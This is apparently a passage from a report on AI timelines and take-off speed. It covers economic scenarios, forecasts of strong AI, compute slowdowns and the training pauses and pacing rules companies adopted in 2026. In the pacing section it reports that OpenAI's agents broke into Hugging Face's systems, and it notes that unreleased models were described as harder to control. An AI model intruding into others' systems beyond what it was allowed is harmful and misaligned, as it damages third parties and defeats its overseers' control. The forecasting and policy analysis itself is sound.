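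By September 2026 people were using AI much more, but Korinek and colleagues still found relatively small effects on employment and wages. They say this could mean either that AI's economic effects will stay small or that a much larger change has only just started. They compare these possibilities using three scenarios for the United States, without assigning probabilities.

| Scenario for 2030 | Output compared with no AI | Other effects |
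|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | Unemployment up by 0.1 points |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | Employment in intellectual jobs down 4% |
| Extreme | 32% higher | Growth of 15% a year; labour's share of income down from 60% to 45%; nearly one in five workers in intellectual jobs unemployed |

Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so data for 2026 can't distinguish between them. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's intellectual work by 2030. Because the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, even 15% growth isn't an upper limit. When the economists put the median answers from a survey of 10,980 American adults into the model, the result was close to the substantial scenario.

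Professional forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth differ widely. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to American output over ten years, with people who think 30% growth *a year* is plausible, which would increase output nearly fourteenfold over the same period. They differ mainly because they disagree about what AI will be able to do. Acemoglu's figure assumes that AI will affect only 4.6% of tasks within a decade, which is reasonable for the AI of 2024 but rules out strong AI.

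The record so far is evidence against predictions that AI would have transformed economic output by now. It is much weaker evidence about strong AI, which would remove many of the limits on present systems.

### Superintelligence first, or revenue first?

People who expect a large transformation disagree about what the public would see beforehand. Planned Obsolescence describes a fast view, in which life outside the AI companies would look fairly normal until superintelligence existed. The company or country that had it might then turn a six-month lead in AI into a centuries-long lead in weapons. On the slow view, people would notice new robots, chip factories and power stations even before AI could do all of a scientist's thinking.

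A second version of the slow view is that if AI improves smoothly, it should be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year before the economy starts to double every year, because customers would pay for the weaker systems along the way. Someone who expects a sudden leap should be less surprised if it came when AI was earning very little. Suppose they thought the leap was equally likely to come during each of the six tenfold increases in yearly revenue between $10 million and $10 trillion. AI has already passed the first two, up to $1 billion, without a leap, which rules out a third of the possibilities. Reaching $100 billion without a leap would rule out two-thirds.

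This argument works only against people who accept that range. Someone who thinks superintelligence will need a new kind of algorithm can reply that today's AI earnings are unrelated to when somebody finds it, and that AI could become as valuable as the internet before then. High revenue also doesn't guarantee that the economy changes before superintelligence arrives. If AI earned $100 billion a year and its revenue tripled annually, reaching $10 trillion would take more than four years. A software intelligence explosion during the first of those years would produce superintelligence when revenue was only $300 billion, a fraction of 1% of world output.

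How far AI capability could run ahead of the economy depends on whether further progress needs resources from the rest of the economy. While progress requires more chips, somebody has to pay for them and supply the power, and Cunningham and colleagues note that slow growth in the wider economy could eventually limit how many chips companies can buy. AI that brought in little revenue would then also improve slowly. If better software alone could sustain the acceleration, AI companies would need much less from outside, and superintelligence could arrive before most businesses had finished adopting earlier systems. Even then, the first large effects might be harmful. Jones observes that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may speed up its dangers, because an attacker has to break only one of the links that must all hold for production to work.

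## How does take-off speed affect the date of the transition?

The date of superintelligence is the date of strong AI plus the length of the take-off. A forecast of superintelligence in 2035 could therefore mean strong AI in 2034 and a one-year take-off, or strong AI in 2029 and a six-year take-off.

### Start dates and lengths

Forecasts of the starting date differ by more than twenty years. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) gives Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder as mid-2028 and Lifland's as mid-2030. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The table adds three take-off lengths to each date.

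| Start | Six-month take-off | Three-year take-off | Fifteen-year take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, automated coder: mid-2028 | End of 2028 | Mid-2031 | Mid-2043 |
| Lifland, automated coder: mid-2030 | End of 2030 | Mid-2033 | Mid-2045 |
| Metaculus, first general AI: October 2032 | April 2033 | October 2035 | October 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI: 2050 | 2050 or 2051 | 2053 | 2065 |

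The rows start from different events. An automated coder only has to replace a company's programmers, while the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI has to be better than nine-tenths of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is close to strong AI. If it takes a year to get from an automated coder to strong AI, the first two rows should be a year later to be comparable with the last. Someone can also expect one milestone earlier than another forecaster does and the other later. For example, a commenter on the forum copy of *Q1 2026 timelines update* expects the automated coder slightly earlier than Lifland does, but AI that matches top experts slightly later.

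Adding two medians doesn't generally give the median of the total, either. Suppose strong AI is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 20 years away, and the take-off is equally likely to last six months, 3 years or 15 years, regardless of when it starts. The medians are 4 and 3 years, which add up to 7. The median wait for superintelligence is 17 years, because four of the nine equally likely totals are below 17 and four are above it. Possible long delays in either stage raise the median total, but the separate medians don't reflect how long those delays could be.

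Forecast start dates can change quickly. In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved earlier from late 2029, and Lifland's from early 2032. Newer METR data led them to assume that time horizons double every 4 or 4.5 months, instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thinks an automated coder needs, at 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change alone removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months. The AI Futures Project reported in August that its dates had since moved slightly earlier. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can do months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, which is close to Kokotajlo's date.

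### Which of the two matters more?

Suppose someone thinks strong AI could arrive at any time between 2028 and 2050. Learning that take-off will last three years rather than six months changes their expected date for the transition by only two and a half years, because most of their uncertainty is about when strong AI will arrive. Take-off speed matters much more to someone who is confident that strong AI will arrive between 2028 and 2030 but thinks take-off could last either six months or fifteen years. Almost all of their uncertainty about the date comes from the length of the take-off.

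If the start and the length are independent, their variances add, so the larger uncertainty contributes disproportionately to the total. With standard deviations of 8 years for the start and 2 years for the length, the total has a standard deviation of √(8² + 2²), or about 8.2 years. Knowing the length exactly would reduce that only to 8 years.

Late start dates also tend to be more uncertain than early ones. In a discussion of its model, the AI Futures Project explained that computing power and the number of researchers grow more slowly further into the future, so the same uncertainty about how much progress remains produces a wider range of dates. For example, if estimates of the effective compute needed for strong AI span a factor of 100, the possible dates span two years when effective compute grows tenfold a year, but more than four years when it grows threefold.

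The transition's start date should become clearer as strong AI gets closer, but its length may not, because the feedback that would determine the length is weak until AI does much of the research.

### Slow take-offs can start earlier

The two terms are not independent, because AI can speed up research before it is as good as a human expert. The more useful the weaker systems are, the sooner strong AI arrives.

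In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson measures take-off from the point when AI can perform 20% of cognitive tasks to the point when it can perform 100%. He reports that in his model, if the difficulty of building AGI stays the same, making the take-off two years shorter delays AGI by three years. For example, if AI would otherwise reach 20% in 2030 and 100% in 2035, shortening the take-off from five years to three would move the 20% point to 2035 and AGI to 2038. The same total progress is needed, but people have to do more of it without much help from AI. Christiano's picture of a slow take-off has the same consequence, because in it AI that falls a little short of transforming the world is already valuable.

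Davidson also finds a connection in the opposite direction, because if AGI is easy to build, there is less room for a large gap between AI that can do a fifth of the work and AI that can do all of it. The take-off is then both early and fast. He found it hard to get a take-off of more than ten years from his model unless AGI needed at least 10^38 calculations, a hundred times his median. Early dates should therefore go with short take-offs among forecasters who disagree about how hard AGI is, but with long ones among those who agree. The table takes start dates from one forecaster and lengths from another, which can produce combinations that neither would accept. The least plausible entry is probably a take-off that begins in 2028 and lasts fifteen years.

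Evidence published in November 2026 suggests that AI is already hastening the arrival of strong AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on the company's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no sign of a significant bottleneck. Staff using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, though such reports tend to overstate the gain.

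If strong AI were four years away at the old pace, progress at 1.9 times that pace would bring it about two years closer. However, a forecaster whose model already accounts for AI's help with progress would count that help twice by subtracting those two years.

The finding depends on models that Anthropic has not released, which may be why the public ECI record shows no comparable acceleration in 2026. It is also hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details could help other developers go faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (cited here as thezvi) reports that the assessment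 led many people to expect strong AI sooner. He says a naive extrapolation puts AI that builds its successors without people less than a year away, but one year's data from one company is limited evidence for that projection.

### Short timelines with a slow take-off

A late arrival might also make the take-off more abrupt, because companies would have more chips to run the new system on. If the stock of chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would be 36 times as large after a three-year delay, so strong AI would begin with 36 times as many AI researchers. With λ at 0.5, the initial speed-up would be six times as large.

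In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many at the company thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow take-off. A forum post from that year, *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, sets out the strongest case for this view without fully endorsing it, and grants that a slow take-off after a long wait would be better still. It argues that a slow take-off is more likely if it begins soon, while unused computing power is scarce and only a few companies, most of them aware of the risks, have to coordinate. It also argues that time during the take-off is more useful than time before it, because researchers can test safety methods on very capable systems and governments can respond to something they have seen. Reaching AGI sooner could therefore make sense if it allowed more months at the dangerous stage.

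One commenter objected that nobody can simply choose a slow take-off, since its speed depends mostly on the technology. Companies can more easily start the take-off earlier than slow it down, so they might lose time beforehand without making the take-off any slower.

Another commenter estimated the effect of a six-month pause in AI development. If better algorithms and better hardware contribute equally to progress, the pause would stop only half of it, because hardware would keep improving. The world would gain six months at today's level but lose about three months later, when developers catch up. The pause would therefore be worthwhile unless a month during the take-off is worth more than two months now. A third commenter estimated that, for safety research, a month during the take-off is worth ten months now, which would make the pause a net loss.

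But the overhang grows only if chip production continues during the pause. The same commenter suggested that hardware might be easier to restrain than software, because a few firms in a fragile supply chain could slow everyone down. Limits on chip production would delay strong AI without building up a stock of chips for it to use. A company that argued for moving quickly because chips were scarce would weaken its case by trying to increase the supply.

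The case assumed that the leading developers were all Western and could coordinate fairly easily. That assumption has become less plausible, because by late 2026 American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Anthropic's chief executive. A late start also does not clearly imply a fast take-off. Davidson points out that hardware may be close to its physical limits by then, so computing power would grow more slowly.

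### If computing power grows more slowly

Slower growth in computing power could delay both strong AI and what follows. METR has studied the effect on time horizons in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which uses a simple proportion:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

If horizons have been doubling every four months and the growth rate of training compute halves, horizons will double every eight months. The paper projects compute growth using OpenAI's own spending forecasts up to 2030, then assumes that growth continues at the 2029–30 rate.

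A slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones. Suppose a time horizon needs six more doublings to reach some length at 50% reliability and nine to reach it at 80%. At four months per doubling, these take 24 and 36 months. If the growth rate halves after 24 months, the 50% milestone arrives on time, but the last three doublings for the 80% milestone take eight months each, so it arrives a year late. Strong AI would need to be reliable on very long tasks, so a slowdown could delay it much more than it delays the next few milestones.

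If chip production grew more slowly during the take-off, a take-off that relies on more chips would take longer, but a software intelligence explosion would hardly be affected. In nine months the stock of chips would grow about 2.4-fold at the recent rate and 1.6-fold at half that rate, a small difference compared with the gains such an explosion would need from software.

The formula's weak point is that it assumes a fixed ratio of horizon growth to compute growth. METR later concluded in its assessment of Anthropic that capabilities were improving faster even though training compute was not growing any faster. If AI labour can raise the ratio, it could offset some or all of a slowdown.

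### Pauses and pacing

Companies can also slow down on purpose, and some did in 2026. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI explained a pause in training models for release. Its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level of cyber capability in its safety framework. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources to safety. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August.

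In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps that he summarises in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): companies should give independent evaluators access like that of employees; democratic governments and industry should together govern the pace of AI; and the United States should seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call for a slowdown, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it.

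Later that month Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. Evaluators and auditors could give governments the evidence to decide when to slow research, though they don't slow it by themselves.

Holding back a finished model has little direct effect on the speed of research. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, but released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. It also describes Axios interviews with more than two dozen people who knew about discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. They said the companies' unreleased models were more capable and harder to control, and that the options under debate included keeping future models inside the laboratories or halting the training of more advanced ones.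 Of these two options, only a halt would slow the take-off in capabilities. Unreleased models could still speed up research, as they already do at Anthropic, and the public would have less warning.

In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues, which makes up for part of the delay. It also reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and related teams, with more than 100 other employees to follow.

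The news reports may have made the delay look newer than it was. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported it as disclosed on 30 November. But Anthropic's share prospectus had mentioned a delay of "more than a month" on 26 October, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Tech Trenches also objects that outsiders don't know the original starting date or what would count as sufficient progress, and that Anthropic released new products during the same period. It accepts that something was probably postponed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

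A pause by one company can delay superintelligence by no more than that company's lead. If the leader stops for six weeks while its nearest rival, a month behind, keeps working, superintelligence is delayed by a month. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Even if all of them stopped together, they could gain only 6 to 12 months before a Chinese company caught up, unless China slowed down too.

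### A minimum wait between generations

Anthropic has also adopted a rule that directly affects take-off. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it waits 14 days before using that model to make future models more capable. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days and wants the law to require this of every leading company.

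A wait of this kind sets a minimum time for each round of improvement. In the hypothetical example below, AI goes through ten rounds. Without any wait, the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before.

| Wait between rounds | Time for ten rounds | Most rounds possible in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | No fixed limit |
| 14 days | 28 months | 26 |
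| 60 days | 42 months | 6 |
| 90 days | 51 months | 4 |

A rule requiring a 90-day wait before each round would add little delay today. Most of the delay would come during an intelligence explosion, when progress would otherwise be fastest. The wait would lengthen the last seven rounds from three months in total to about two years.

The real effect would be smaller, since a company could keep using its older models and might aim for larger gains in each round. Anthropic also exempts alignment and security research, and Tech Trenches points out that the company itself decides what qualifies. A law with outside inspectors would be more reliable, but Amodei's version was still only a proposal as of early December 2026.

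Within hours of Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, instead proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Such a limit would stop the take-off at a chosen level until people agreed to raise it, however quickly AI had reached that level. It would require a measure of capability that developers couldn't easily evade.

Critics doubt that a company can restrain a race it is trying to lead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (cited as thezvi) argues that by racing towards superintelligence to spread good safety practices, Anthropic encourages its rivals to race too. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead accelerates the field, but says a leading company has more influence over what the others do.

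The known delays of 2026 lasted weeks or a few months and partly overlapped, so they shift the expected date by much less than the two years between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians. A law or an international agreement could have a far larger effect, but the AI Futures Project's forecast and Davidson's guess about the time from AGI to superintelligence exclude such effects by design. Anyone who uses these estimates to predict real dates has to add the expected delay, whether before or after strong AI. If governments intervened and superintelligence arrived late, the delay alone would not show that the estimates were wrong about the technology.

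### What the extra time is worth

A longer take-off gives people more time to notice a danger, correct it and agree on what to do. If a government needs a year to pass a law and starts when the take-off begins, a six-month take-off would be over before the law passed, but a three-year take-off would leave two years to enforce it. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares slow political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

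Extra time matters most where defences are slower than threats. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that designs both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to patients one at a time. In cybersecurity, by contrast, AI might speed up both attack and defence. It could also accelerate safety research, so doubling the speed of take-off would not necessarily halve the protection.

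Delay also postpones the benefits. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures and other inventions forward by years or decades, and people who would have lived to use them may die during a long delay. Amodei cites these benefits as one reason not to stop AI development. He also argues that stopping would be infeasible and that authoritarian states must not be the first to develop powerful AI. The delays he prefers would postpone the benefits by months instead of decades, but he has not shown that they are long enough to make the systems safe.
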